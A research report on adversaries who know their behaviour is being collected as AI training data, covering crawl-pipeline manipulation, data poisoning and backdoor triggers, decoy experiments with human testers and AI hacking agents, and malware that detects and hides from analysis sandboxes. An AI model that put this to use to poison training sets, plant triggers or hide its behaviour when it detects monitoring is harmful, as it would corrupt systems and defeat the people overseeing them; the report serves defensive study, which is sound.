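# Adversaries who know that data is being collected for AI, and how they interfere with it

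## How AI developers collect data and what an adversary can know about it

Machine learning systems learn from examples. A spam filter learns from emails that people have sorted into spam and ordinary mail, a driving system from camera footage, and a chatbot from text that people wrote, mostly for other reasons. Some of those writers know that a developer is collecting their text, and a few of them want the system to fail, to make a particular mistake, or to go without their data. Computer security researchers have worked on the problem for two decades. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the earliest known attack on training data to 2006. The attack targeted a program that learned to recognise computer worms.

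In this report, the collector is whoever gathers data to train, tune or test an AI system, and the adversary is anyone who wants that system to fail, be wrong or do without the data. The word "adversary" describes a position relative to the collector and doesn't imply wrongdoing. An illustrator who alters her pictures so that image generators learn nothing useful from them is an adversary of the company that copies them, and she may well be in the right. A fraudster who keeps his newest trick away from accounts that a bank is watching is an adversary of the bank. An army that hides its vehicles when a satellite passes is an adversary of whoever trains a vehicle detector on the images. AI companies can be both collectors and adversaries, since they collect other people's web pages but also try to make their chatbots' answers less useful to rivals who train models on them (distillation).

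### From web page to training set

The collection pipeline is the series of steps between a source and a training set: finding, fetching or recording, labelling, filtering and storing. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes one in detail. The models' training text, Dolma 3, comes mostly from web pages.

The institute took those pages from 104 archives, with a cutoff at the end of 2024, made by Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies part of the web and gives the copies away. Outsiders have the most direct access to the pipeline through Common Crawl's crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically. Anyone who runs a website chooses what the crawler receives from it, and anyone who can post a comment or edit a wiki can do the same on a smaller scale. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a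 site owner can also turn the crawler away with a line in robots.txt, a text file listing pages that crawlers should leave alone, or help it find the site's pages by providing a list of them.

Next, software strips out each page's code and keeps the text. A series of filters then drops documents that come from blocklisted addresses, are too short or too long, are full of symbols or internal repetition, contain common spam phrases, or are not in English. This cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. An outsider can't alter these programs but can write a web page that passes them.

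Labelling in this pipeline is automatic. One classifier sorts documents into 24 topics and another scores their quality. The quality classifier was trained on examples of good text from published collections of questions, answers and chatbot conversations. Some of those conversations came from ordinary users, so outsiders had a small, indirect influence on what counts as good text. The developers then chose how much to take from each topic and quality band, favouring science and software. The result was 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about three quarters of them from web pages. Once the files are in storage, only an insider, an intruder or a supplier with access can change them.

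Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) argue in *Threat Modeling for AI* that a website owner's control usually weakens further down the pipeline. An owner can change her own pages at will, but she can only contribute to the dataset as a whole and influence the trained model.

### From sensor to training set

An outsider's position is different when the data comes from sensors. *SoK*, a survey of machine learning security by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), gives the example of a self-driving car. A camera records the road, software turns the image into pixels, a model classifies the pixels as a stop sign, and the car stops. To train such a model, a developer sends out cars with cameras, selects useful stretches of video, has people label the signs and pedestrians in them, discards bad footage and stores the rest.

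When developers collect data with camera cars on public roads, they own the recording device and choose the route, and pedestrians have no equivalent of robots.txt to ask not to be recorded. But anyone can put a sticker on a sign, wear something unusual, or stay at home on the day the cars come through. If an outside firm labels the images, its workers can change what the model learns an image shows without altering the image itself. The developer controls selection and storage unless someone breaks in. A pedestrian therefore has roughly the same access as a website owner, with the large difference that a website can send a crawler a page no human visitor sees, while a sign on a public road looks the same to the camera and everyone else.

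### What, when, by whom and how

An adversary's awareness is what it knows or believes about data collection. It has four parts, and each lets the adversary do something different.

An adversary who knows *what* a developer collects can focus on sources that reach the training set, or move its real activity to places that don't. Much of this information is public for web text, since Common Crawl publishes an index of the addresses in every archive. However, its crawler normally takes a random subset of a site's pages, so a site's owner can learn that the site is a source but can't predict which pages will be included next time.

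An adversary who knows when data is collected can act differently for that period and then go back to normal. In 2026 Common Crawl ran crawls from 8 to 21 May (Common Crawl, *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026), from 2 to 18 June (Common Crawl, *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026) and from 7 to 20 August (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). These announcements come after the crawls, but the schedule is not hard to guess. Wikipedia's snapshots, which are stored copies of the whole site, are more predictable because they are taken at known times. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a model report from April 2026, describes training on Common Crawl pages up to October 2025, so an adversary could wait half a year or more for a page to affect a released model.

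An adversary who knows *who* is collecting the data can single out that collector, by refusing it or by showing it something that other visitors don't get. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, gives its name with each request and uses published network addresses. Common Crawl's *CCBot* page warns that other crawlers falsely use the name, so the addresses are a more reliable way to identify it. A site owner who relies on the name alone will sometimes target the wrong crawler.

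An adversary who knows how a collector processes data can shape material so that it survives or drops out. For example, the Dolma 3 pipeline removes exact copies across all its archives, so a thousand identical pages count as one. Where it finds near-copies, it keeps the one that Common Crawl fetched last, which means a slightly edited version can replace an older original. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a 15-trillion-token collection from 96 Common Crawl snapshots whose makers removed duplicates within each snapshot separately. A page that stays online for years can therefore enter that collection many times. Someone who wants a model to see a sentence often would need opposite tactics for the two datasets, and someone who knew only that both use Common Crawl wouldn't know which tactic to use for which.

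European law now makes public much of how AI developers collect data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers of general-purpose AI models to name their crawlers, describe the crawlers' behavior, give the period of collection, and list the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content (less for small firms). It does not require them to disclose the exact mix of sources or the details of curation, which it treats as trade secrets. The summaries are meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, but adversaries can read them too. Open projects such as Olmo go further and also publish how they process their data.

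Adversaries also differ in how much they know about a dataset. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues distinguish an adversary who can read all of it from one who can read part of it, one who can only infer its properties from some visible effect, and one who can only observe that someone is using it. A site owner with server logs can see that CCBot visited, but for most commercial models she can only guess whether the text got through the filters.

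### Withholding, altering and planting

An adversary with some of this knowledge can respond in three ways. *Withholding* keeps a behaviour or signal out of the record, and so out of the training data. The fraudster does this when he saves his trick for unwatched accounts, and a website does it openly when it blocks a crawler. *Altering* changes the record of something real, as when the illustrator adjusts the pixels of a picture she drew. *Planting* adds material that would not otherwise exist, such as pages written only for a crawler to find.

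Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as inserting or modifying training samples, which covers planting and altering data. The definition leaves out withholding data, and I think this omission matters in practice.

Withholding data leaves nothing to inspect, whereas a planted page is in the files, where a filter or a person might notice it. Withholding also requires no access to the dataset, only a fair idea of where and when the collector is looking. The security catalogue MITRE D3FEND includes something close to it. Among the ways to corrupt a detector's training data, its *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion* lists biased sampling that leaves out rare but critical signs of an attack.

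### The same-distribution assumption

All three responses undermine a basic assumption of machine learning, that every example comes from one fixed but unknown probability distribution D. In the standard theory, as Papernot and colleagues set it out, each example is a pair (x, y), an input and its correct answer. The risk of a prediction rule is its average error over D. The learner has no access to D, so it picks the rule with the lowest average error on a sample of n examples. If the sample is large enough for the family of rules under consideration, then with probability at least 1 − δ the risk of the chosen rule is within ε of the lowest risk that any rule in the family can reach. Developers estimate the chosen rule's risk on test examples kept out of training.

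The guarantee holds only if the training examples, the test examples and the inputs in later use all come from D. This assumption is often accurate enough for photographs of birds, but it fails when the source reacts to being recorded. The data then follow one distribution during collection and another when the system is in use. Papernot and colleagues argue that in most attacks, an adversary changes D either during collection or during use.

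Suppose that one payment in a thousand would normally use a new kind of fraud, but the fraudsters avoid it while the bank gathers data. The bank trains a detector and tests it on payments from the same period, and the detector scores 100%. In use, it misses every payment of the new kind, but its overall accuracy is still 99.9%. A larger sample would not have helped, because more data only improves the estimate for the kinds of payment recorded, and the new fraud was not among them. The average also hides the failure, since the theory guarantees a low error overall but not on any particular rare case.

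### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

Poisoning happens before or during training and changes what the model learns. Evasion happens after training, when the adversary changes an input so that the finished model gives a wrong output. The same physical act can be either. A sticker on a stop sign is evasion if it fools a passing car whose model is already trained, and poisoning if a developer's camera car records the sign and the footage is used for training. If a system keeps learning while in use, one input can be both. The fraudster who withholds a trick needs neither, because the detector was not trained on anything like it and he has no reason to disguise it.

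Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning by its effect. What they call availability poisoning makes a model worse on nearly everything. For example, an attacker might send spam stuffed with words from ordinary mail, so that the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and blocks real messages until its users switch it off. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer only for a few chosen inputs, such as one malicious program that the attacker wants a virus scanner to let through.

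A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. To build one into an image classifier, an attacker adds a small patch to some of the training pictures and gives them all the same false label. The model learns to connect the patch with the label, and then gives that label to any picture with the patch. The trigger can also be a physical object, such as sunglasses worn in front of a face recognition camera. The attacker must get the trigger into both the training data and, later, the model's input.

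An attacker does not always need to control the labels. Companies that train malware detectors accept suspicious files from the public and label them with antivirus tools, so an attacker can submit a file that the company then labels as it would any other. Attacks without control over labels generally need more poisoned examples, but they fit how many real pipelines work.

Sabotage of the whole model is the easiest of these to notice because ordinary accuracy tests show the damage. A model with a backdoor can pass the same tests if none of the test inputs contain the trigger.

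### Telling interference from noise and change

Most bad data does not come from an adversary. Sensors break, tired workers click the wrong label, and websites publish mistakes. The world also changes as people adopt new slang and machines wear out, which engineers call drift. In joint guidance, security agencies in four countries treat drift and malicious changes to data as separate risks, and note that data from third parties can be inaccurate by accident or by intent (NSA, CISA and partners, 2025).

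The data alone may not show whether an error is accidental or deliberate, since a single wrong label can look the same either way. Many errors together sometimes form a pattern, because an adversary's errors cluster where they help the adversary, while accidental ones occur regardless of what would hurt the collector. But accidental errors can cluster too (a faulty camera always fails in the same way), and a careful adversary can spread its errors out. A better clue is whether a source changes when it has reason to think that a collector is watching. Equipment wear and changing slang are poor explanations for such a change, because they don't depend on collection.

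Retraining a model to keep up with harmless changes can give an adversary a way in. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors that monitor the sensors of industrial plants for signs of a cyberattack. Normal readings shift as a plant ages, so operators often retrain the detector on recent data. An attacker who knows this can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during the retraining period, so that the detector learns to accept them as normal and raises no alarm when the real attack comes. Operators could prevent this by no longer retraining, but the detector would then fit the plant a little worse each month.

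## Experiments on attackers who know about decoys

The attacker in the industrial plant knows when operators collect data and acts on that knowledge. The best controlled experiments on how people behave with such knowledge come from network security, where researchers have studied decoys. A decoy is a false target, such as a computer with no real use or a password that opens nothing. Ordinary users have no reason to touch one, so contact with it is strong evidence of an intruder. A honeypot is a decoy computer that records what intruders do, and defenders can use its records to train attack detectors.

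In these experiments, researchers warned some attackers about decoys but not others. Most of the human attackers were professional testers, whom organisations hire to break into their networks and report the weaknesses.

### The pilot study

*Friend or Faux* (Ferguson-Walter, LaFon and Shade, 2017) describes a pilot study with one team of three experts. The study had four phases, about six months apart, on a working research network (Ferguson-Walter, 2022, *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*).

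In the first phase, the team didn't know about the decoys, which made up 19% of the machines on that part of the network but drew 83% of the attacks. When attacks failed, the team blamed its own typing or tools. Before the second phase, the researchers told the team that the network had decoys and that it had fallen for them. The team then avoided machines running Windows XP, which it had attacked first in the first phase because they looked the weakest, and turned to Windows 7. This didn't help, because the network had real machines and decoys of both types.

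In the third phase, the researchers told the testers that decoys were present but had removed them all. The testers spent much of their time looking for decoys, confidently labelled some real machines as decoys, and never concluded that there were none.

Before the fourth phase, the researchers gave the team the decoy system's user guide and marketing material. The team still found decoys harder to identify than it had expected, but it now knew what set off an alert. This let it avoid detection by using slower, older techniques and sending no packets over the network. Earlier, knowing that decoys existed had only made the team cautious. However, the experiment had one team and no comparison group, and the team had practised three times by the fourth phase.

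### The Tularosa study

The follow-up tested many more people and assigned them to conditions at random. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes the design, and *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports the main results. The analysis covers 123 of the 139 professional testers who took part. Each worked alone for a day on a separate copy of a simulated company network with 50 real computers.

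The researchers added 50 decoys for about half the testers. These answered network scans almost exactly as real computers would, but every attack on them failed. Independently of this, about half the testers got one extra line in their instructions: "There may be deception on the network." Together, the two choices produced four groups.

The testers had no fixed target to capture, so the researchers inferred their progress from keystrokes, network traffic, screen recordings and chat messages. They counted the successful attacks that testers reported. They also replayed the recorded traffic through an intrusion detector to count uses of EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows file sharing, and searched the screen recordings for signs that testers had copied valuable files. They measured detection by counting alerts from the decoys.

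| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers analysed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful attacks reported (mean) | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue attempts detected on real machines (mean) | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Testers who took valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Decoys picked as attack targets (mean) | – | – | 1.7 | 3.4 |
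| Minutes until first decoy alert (mean) | – | – | 20.6 | 11.7 |
| Decoy alerts of all kinds (mean) | – | – | 12,090 | 19,668 |
| Testers who tried to log in to a decoy | – | – | 22 | 11 |

Decoys slowed the testers down. Testers who faced them reported significantly fewer successful attacks (p = 0.011), and all of them set off a decoy alert before reporting a success against a real machine. Part of the delay came from having twice as many machines to search. Ferguson-Walter accepts this but points out that decoys in real use also add targets.

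The warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect. Reported successes fell from 8.4 to 4.8, but with groups this small the difference could be chance. Some testers still blamed imaginary traps, and one complained that the network "was filled with deception". Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that the simulated network was too tidy. A working network has misconfigured machines and careless users, which a suspicious attacker can mistake for traps.

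Testers who had both the decoys and the warning made the least progress on all three measures in the table and set off the most alerts. The researchers think the vague warning made people look for the deception. They scanned more machines, which took time and triggered alerts sooner, and the decoys gave them plenty of odd behaviour to investigate. Testers who faced decoys without a warning tended to doubt themselves and try again. Their screens showed 3,015 EternalBlue failure messages, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other groups.

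The warning did little to help testers tell decoys from real machines. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys. According to Ferguson-Walter, warned testers who faced decoys misidentified 45% more machines than unwarned ones.

It is less certain that the warning slowed testers who already faced decoys. They reported almost as many successes with the warning (1.9) as without it (2.3). The significant results for EternalBlue and for the use of stolen passwords compare testers who had both decoys and a warning with testers who had neither, so they don't isolate the warning's effect. Half as many warned testers as unwarned ones tried to log in to a decoy, which the researchers take as a sign that warned testers got less far. Suspicion could also have made them hold back, but the researchers reject this explanation because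 warned testers kept setting off other alerts all day. The researchers also ran many comparisons and left out those without a significant result, so a few of the reported differences may be due to chance.

### Planning a route after a warning

Reeves and Ashenden, in *‘It's Not Paranoia If They're Really After You’* (2025), asked whether warning attackers about decoys changes their route, which matters to anyone who places decoys by predicting where attackers will go. Ten offensive security specialists studied a map of a simulated network with 972 nodes (accounts, computers and user groups) and explained how they would get from a few accounts they already controlled to the group of top-level administrators. The researchers then told them that some nodes were decoys and asked them to plan again.

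The routes were planned on a map with no decoys. The researchers then took decoy positions from an algorithm that assumes attackers take the shortest route, and checked which of the planned routes would have hit a decoy.

Six participants gave usable routes both before and after the warning, because the other four could not name a specific route once they knew about decoys. Among the six, the average route grew from 6.7 to 7.7 nodes (p = 0.109). The algorithm needed six decoys to catch every route both before and after the warning. With five or fewer, it caught a smaller share of routes after the warning than before.

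Six pairs are too few to draw a firm conclusion. There was also no comparison group that planned twice without a warning, and people who have just described their best route may choose a longer one simply because someone asks them to think again. The interviews are more informative. One participant was at first pleased to find an account called "T0 DEFAULT ADMIN USER" within reach, but after the warning thought it looked like bait and was inclined to avoid it. A collector who used that account as a decoy would record unsuspecting attackers but miss some of those who suspected a trap.

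### AI agents as attackers

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on AI agents, language models that can use hacking tools on their own. The most widely reported figures come from *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security vendor Horizon3 that draws on a preprint by Prinos, Brush and Denton. The 21 models they tested attacked the decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human testers. Even when a model identified a trap in its written reasoning, it attacked the trap about 73% of the time.

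The human figures match those in *Honeyquest* (2024), a questionnaire study in which people marked what they would attack in samples of files and web traffic. The participants risked nothing by choosing a trap, so the comparison is weak evidence of how humans or models behave during a real break-in.

*Rouxii*, a university study (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), isolates the effect of knowledge better. It tested agents built on three mid-sized open models, giving them the same scanning tools and the same mixture of honeypots and real services as targets. One version of each agent saw the raw scan results, and the other also received notes on how to recognise the honeypots in use. The notes raised correct identification from 19% to 97% and reduced false alarms on the one real service from 7 in 142 to 1 in 142. The telltale signs were in both versions' results almost every time,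 but the agents without notes rarely took them as evidence of a honeypot.

Cordeiro and colleagues also tested a bare warning by asking each agent for its next move, then asking again after telling it that honeypots were present. Agents without the notes then abandoned 23% of the targets they had chosen to attack, including real services, while agents with the notes abandoned 40%. As in the pilot study, specific knowledge affected detection much more than knowing only that decoys were present. The notes covered the same honeypots used in the test, though, so an agent would probably do worse against an unfamiliar one. Developers are already building this caution into tools, and *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites attack agents that skip machines they suspect are honeypots.

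An attacker can also miss a decoy without suspecting anything. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) put decoys next to a real leaked key, which works like a password, and in both trial runs a small model took the key and never looked at the decoys. Ghifiardi then compared three setups, with 20 sessions each, using another small model as the attacker. The agent stole the records in every session when the leak was open and in none when it was closed. When a fake key replaced the real one, the agent again stole nothing, but in 19 sessions it used the fake key and the system cut it off. The decoy therefore added no protection beyond closing the leak, but it produced a record of the attack.

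Tracebit (2026), a company that sells decoys, reports a much larger protective effect. Seven models averaged 2.48 objectives per run without deception and 0.23 when nine kinds of deception were used. The two results are compatible because Tracebit's baseline was a system without deception, while Ghifiardi's was a repaired system.

### Announcing or concealing decoys

Reeves and Ashenden argue for announcing decoys, for instance in job advertisements or press releases, because the news alone may slow attackers or send them elsewhere. Many defenders have assumed instead that decoys work only if attackers don't know about them. Reeves and Ashenden think an announcement could work even before an organisation has installed any decoys. The third phase of the pilot supports that idea, but the much larger Tularosa study found no significant effect from a warning without decoys.

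The case for announcing decoys that do exist is better, as long as the announcement is vague. In the Tularosa study, testers who were warned about decoys set off more alerts than unwarned testers and got no further. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect attackers to be harder to catch if they know the decoy product, its location and its settings, and both the pilot and the AI experiment support this. However, attackers can learn some details without being told. One of Reeves and Ashenden's participants suggested that a sophisticated attacker might buy the same product and study its decoys.

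If announcing the decoys sends an attacker to an easier target, the defender benefits, but someone collecting training data loses an example. Attackers who pay attention to such announcements are the most likely to leave, so the remaining data would over-represent careless ones. A collector would therefore usually prefer to conceal the decoys, at least until attackers learn of them anyway. Game theory models, covered later in this report, treat the choice between announcing and concealing decoys as a contest in which each side anticipates the other.

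### From decoys to training data

None of these experiments tested awareness of data collection for AI. According to Ferguson-Walter and colleagues, all the Tularosa testers knew that the researchers would monitor them, so only their awareness of deception varied. An attacker who suspects a decoy wants to avoid being caught immediately, but one who knows that the recording will train a detector also has a reason to hold back techniques for later use. Such an attacker might also fake a pattern of behavior to mislead the detector. The experiments show that a short warning can change what people do on a monitored network, but they don't show how much knowing about the training would change it.

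The participants also had less to lose than criminals. They were paid, no defender was fighting back, and a noisy attack had no consequences. They had one day for work that more than half of them said normally takes at least a week. Real attackers could be more patient and careful, but not necessarily. Participants in Reeves and Ashenden's study noted that overworked security staff dismiss many genuine alerts, so an attacker who knows this may not worry much about triggering a decoy.

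The Tularosa figures show how a warning can make training data misleading. Suppose a collector records only unwarned attackers and builds a detector that looks for attempts to log in to a decoy. It would catch 22 of the 30 unwarned testers, or 73%, but only 11 of the 30 warned testers, or 37%. Testing it on more unwarned attackers would not reveal this drop. If a share w of attackers has heard about the decoys, the expected detection rate is 0.73(1 − w) + 0.37w, which is 55% when w = 0.5.

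Warned testers set off 41% more of the alerts that a single packet triggers, but 20% fewer of those that require repeated contact with one decoy, so the collector couldn't correct for the warning's effect by scaling all the numbers up or down. Individuals may also react in opposite ways. *Cyber expert feedback* (2023), a questionnaire study, found that some experts would become more active when they encountered possible deception and others less active.

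Researchers running an experiment know whom they warned about decoys, but someone collecting data from real attacks seldom knows what an intruder believed and may not be able to tell from the record. *SoK: Honeypots & LLMs* (2025), a review of honeypots and language models, points out that a short visit may mean that the attacker recognised the honeypot or that the attack was simple. A collector who discards short visits as uninteresting could be removing the most cautious attackers from the training set. Some malware makes the problem worse by checking for analysis systems and doing nothing when it finds one.

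AI agents also make decoy records harder to label. Collectors can normally label anyone who touches a decoy as an intruder, without a person checking. But in one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found the fake one, preferred it and lost its access. If such agents become common on a network, some of the "attacks" in the decoy records will be legitimate work, and a detector trained on those records will learn to block legitimate work.

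## Hiding behaviour and appearance from the record

The testers in the decoy experiments had to judge whether something on the network was monitoring them. A malware author can build a similar check into the program, so that it stops or behaves harmlessly when it seems to be running on an analyst's machine. Armies also keep information out of an opponent's records, for example by not using certain radar settings until a war begins. When they can't avoid being photographed, they alter what appears in the images.

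### How analysts record malware

Security companies receive too many suspicious files to analyse them all by hand, and malware writers often scramble their code so that reading it reveals little. Analysts therefore run each file, or sample, in a sandbox, an isolated computer that is usually a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). For a few minutes the sandbox logs what the sample does, such as creating files, changing settings or starting other programs. Analysts call this log a trace. They turn it into a training example by labelling it harmful or harmless, often by counting how many antivirus products flag the file. A detector trained on these examples then runs on customers' computers and judges programs by what they do there.

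Malware authors know much about how sandboxes work, because they can study several that are open-source or on sale. Most sandboxes stop recording after a minute or two. But an author can't know which computer a given copy will land on, so the program has to check whether it is running in a sandbox.

Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes*, sort the cues into generations, each of which spread as sandbox operators countered the previous one. Early samples checked for traces of simulated hardware. Later ones measured time, because some operations take longer on a monitored machine. The next generation checked for signs of wear, because a computer used for a year is full of documents and browsing history, while a fresh sandbox is nearly empty. Other samples look for the analyst's tools, or wait until the recording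 has probably ended.

Sui and colleagues add a fourth generation of checks, which look for traces of AI software. They listed 450 traces from public AI projects and looked for them in seven sandboxes and on three real computers with AI tools. Checks for virtual machines could not reliably tell the sandboxes from the real computers, but twelve of the AI traces appeared on the real computers and in none of the sandboxes. Sandbox operators could plant fake traces, but a slightly closer look exposes shallow fakes, and running real AI software in every sandbox is expensive.

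Three computers are a small sample, and all three belonged to the kind of user who installs AI tools. Malware that relied on this cue would also fail to attack any ordinary office computer without those tools. Attackers have at least started checking for such cues, since Sui and colleagues cite a report of one password-stealing program that checks for a graphics processor before it acts.

### How many samples hide

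Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, ran 183,340 Windows programs under a tool that recognises 53 kinds of check that programs use to detect that they are being analysed. The tool gives many of these checks false answers so that the program keeps running and reveals any further checks. Of the 2016 malware that ran at all, 32.0% used at least one of the checks, compared with 29.8% in 2018 and 40.4% in 2020. The share was 29.6% for malware from targeted campaigns, which are often run by state-backed groups, and 8.4% for harmless software.

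These figures depend on what counts as a check. Maffia and colleagues left out the four most common techniques because ordinary programs use them too. A program may read the mouse pointer's position to open a menu beside it, while malware may read it to see whether anyone is moving the mouse. In about 92% of trials, samples that used one of these four techniques behaved the same whatever result they got. Studies that define checks more broadly report higher figures, up to 80% of malware.

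*A Systematical and longitudinal study of evasive behaviors in windows malware* (Galloro, Polino and colleagues, 2022) examined 45,375 malware samples from 2010 to 2019 for 92 evasion techniques and found that hiding became 12% more common over the decade. In both studies, hiding rose slowly overall, while the mix of techniques changed faster. Neither study covers anything after January 2021.

Hiding can also make attackers miss victims, which may explain part of that change. Maffia and colleagues found that checks for virtual machines had become less common. They suspect this is because companies now run many of their real servers on virtual machines, so malware that avoids them would also avoid valuable victims. Attackers have difficulty hiding from a collector whose recording equipment looks like their target.

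Malware samples usually hide the behaviour worth recording. In nearly three quarters of the malware, only about a tenth of the actions with outside effects, such as writing files or opening connections, came before the first check, and 77% came after the last one. *An In-kernel Forensics Engine for Investigating Evasive Attacks* (2025) describes running 79,544 samples on both physical and virtual machines. Many were far more active on the physical machines. In a group of about 40,000, for example, samples made almost 64% more write operations there.

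Such a difference doesn't prove that a sample was hiding its behaviour, since software can also fail on a virtual machine for unrelated reasons. Its author may also have made it stop for commercial reasons. StealC, a password stealer rented to criminals, checks for several signs of analysis, but it also quits after a fixed date, when the customer's licence runs out. A sandbox that runs an old copy records nothing harmful, and the trace alone doesn't show whether the program detected the sandbox or had expired.

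### What idle samples do to labels and detectors

A malware sample that stays idle during analysis can damage the training data in two ways. Analysts who judge it by its behaviour may label it harmless. If they instead take the label from antivirus products that recognise the file by other means, the label is right but the trace contains no harmful act, and the detector learns that doing very little is a sign of malware.

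When malware samples quit early, analysts also lose finer labels, such as which family a sample belongs to. In *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion*, Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026) had language models read the traces of such samples and write rules that let the sandbox skip the check that made them quit. This worked for 79% of 334 samples and led to 47% more family identifications than existing analysis platforms produced.

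An invented example shows how hiding separates a detector's test score from its performance in use. Let e be the share of malware samples whose real behaviour never reached the record. Let R_seen be the detection rate for behaviour of the recorded kind, and R_hidden the rate for behaviour that stayed out. The detection rate in use is then

R_real = (1 − e)R_seen + eR_hidden.

Suppose that 40% of samples hide their behaviour from the sandbox, and that the detector catches 95% of recorded behaviour but only 20% of hidden behaviour. The share of malware in use that the detector catches, R_real, is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.65, or 65%. The developer measures 95% because the test traces come from the same sandbox.

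The gap of 30 points equals e(R_seen − R_hidden), and better training on the existing traces hardly narrows it. Raising R_seen from 95% to 99% adds 2.4 points to real detection, while exposing the behaviour of half the hiding samples, which lowers e to 20%, adds 15 points.

The 40% in this example is similar to the share of malware that Maffia and colleagues found making checks in 2020, but the two figures measure different things. A check hides malware's behaviour only if the sandbox fails it, and sandbox operators have fixed many of the known weaknesses. When Sui and colleagues ran a public collection of 228 checks against four major sandboxes, 17 succeeded against at least one. However, a sample needs only one working check, and malware authors can write checks that no public collection contains.

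### A measured gap between sandbox and real computers

In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the gap using about a million traces that an antivirus company recorded on its customers' computers in 2018, and a second set from two commercial sandboxes. They set every detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless programs.

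| Where the training traces came from | Where the test traces came from | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Customers' computers | about 17% |
| Customers' computers | Customers' computers | about 49% |

Hiding can't explain all of this. With R_seen = 95% and R_real = 17%, the formula requires 82% of samples to hide successfully, even if the detector caught no hidden behaviour. Kaya and colleagues found other large causes. The traces from customers' computers came only from programs that earlier layers of antivirus software had failed to classify, so they were harder cases. When the researchers gave the sandbox test the same mix of malware families as the customers' traces, one detector's detection rate fell from 93% to 63%, even though the machine hadn't changed.

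Programs also behave differently on different computers, and a sandbox has its own quirks. One of the two sandboxes apparently had a Chinese web browser installed, which some malware infected. Only malware touched that browser in the sandbox, so the browser's name always indicated malware in the training data but was nearly useless for detecting it elsewhere.

Malware that hid its behaviour in the sandbox was easier to catch there, because hiding left very short traces. Kaya and colleagues took 30 malware families and treated nine as likely to hide, because their traces were shorter in the sandbox than on customers' computers. In the sandbox test, the detector caught 90% of samples from those nine families and 83% from the rest. It had learned that very short traces usually come from malware, which was true in the sandbox but false on customers' computers. There it caught 20% of samples from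 the nine families and 23% from the rest, a difference too small to mean much given that the nine families supplied only 49 samples.

The simple formula leaves this effect out. It uses R_seen as a measure of how well the detector has learned the recorded behaviour, but some of the catches in the test are idle samples that the detector flags because they are idle. Hiding can therefore raise the developer's score while real detection gets worse.

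Training on traces from customers' computers is the most promising remedy that Kaya and colleagues found, although 49% is still far from 95%. Few collectors can do this, because it requires many customers who agree to be recorded. Another drawback is that every harmful trace in the collection came from an actual infection. The malware behaves naturally on these computers because they belong to real victims.

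### Wartime reserve modes

A radar sends out pulses with a certain frequency, length and rhythm. In peacetime, armed forces record signals from each other's radars and radios and store their characteristics in libraries that aircraft carry. When an aircraft's receiver picks up pulses, it looks for a match in the library to identify the radar, and the crew or a computer picks a way to jam it.

Wartime reserve modes are settings and procedures that a force leaves unused until war or another emergency, so that an enemy can't study them beforehand. Radars, radios, navigation aids and weapons can all have them. A force that holds some back is withholding data, much like a fraudster who saves a trick for accounts that aren't being watched. Because the force assumes that someone is always listening, it doesn't need to know which aircraft or satellite is doing so on a given day.

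Casterline, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Applications of Machine Learning for Electronic Warfare Emitter Identification and Resource Management*, point out that matching against a library only works for signals that someone has observed before. Replacing the library with a neural network doesn't remove the problem. An ordinary classifier gives each of the K signal types in its training data a raw score z, and converts the scores into confidences with

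p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

These confidences always add up to 1, so the network can't output "none of these". It labels a radar in a reserve mode as whichever known type it resembles most, sometimes with high confidence. To add a type, engineers have to collect examples, label them and retrain the network, and they can't begin until the enemy switches the mode on.

Casterline and colleagues worked on a network that learns how signals differ instead of learning their names. The training uses three signals at a time: an anchor a, a second signal p of the same type, and a third signal n of a different type. The network f turns each into a point in space, and training reduces the quantity

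max(‖f(a) − f(p)‖ − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖ + α, 0).

This loss becomes zero once the anchor is closer to its own kind than to the other signal by at least a margin α. After many rounds, signals of the same type form a cluster, and a new signal that lands far from every cluster is probably a new type. Engineers call this task open-set recognition. *Recognition of Unknown Radar Emitters With Machine Learning* (Charlish and Apfeld, 2021) compares six approaches to it for radar.

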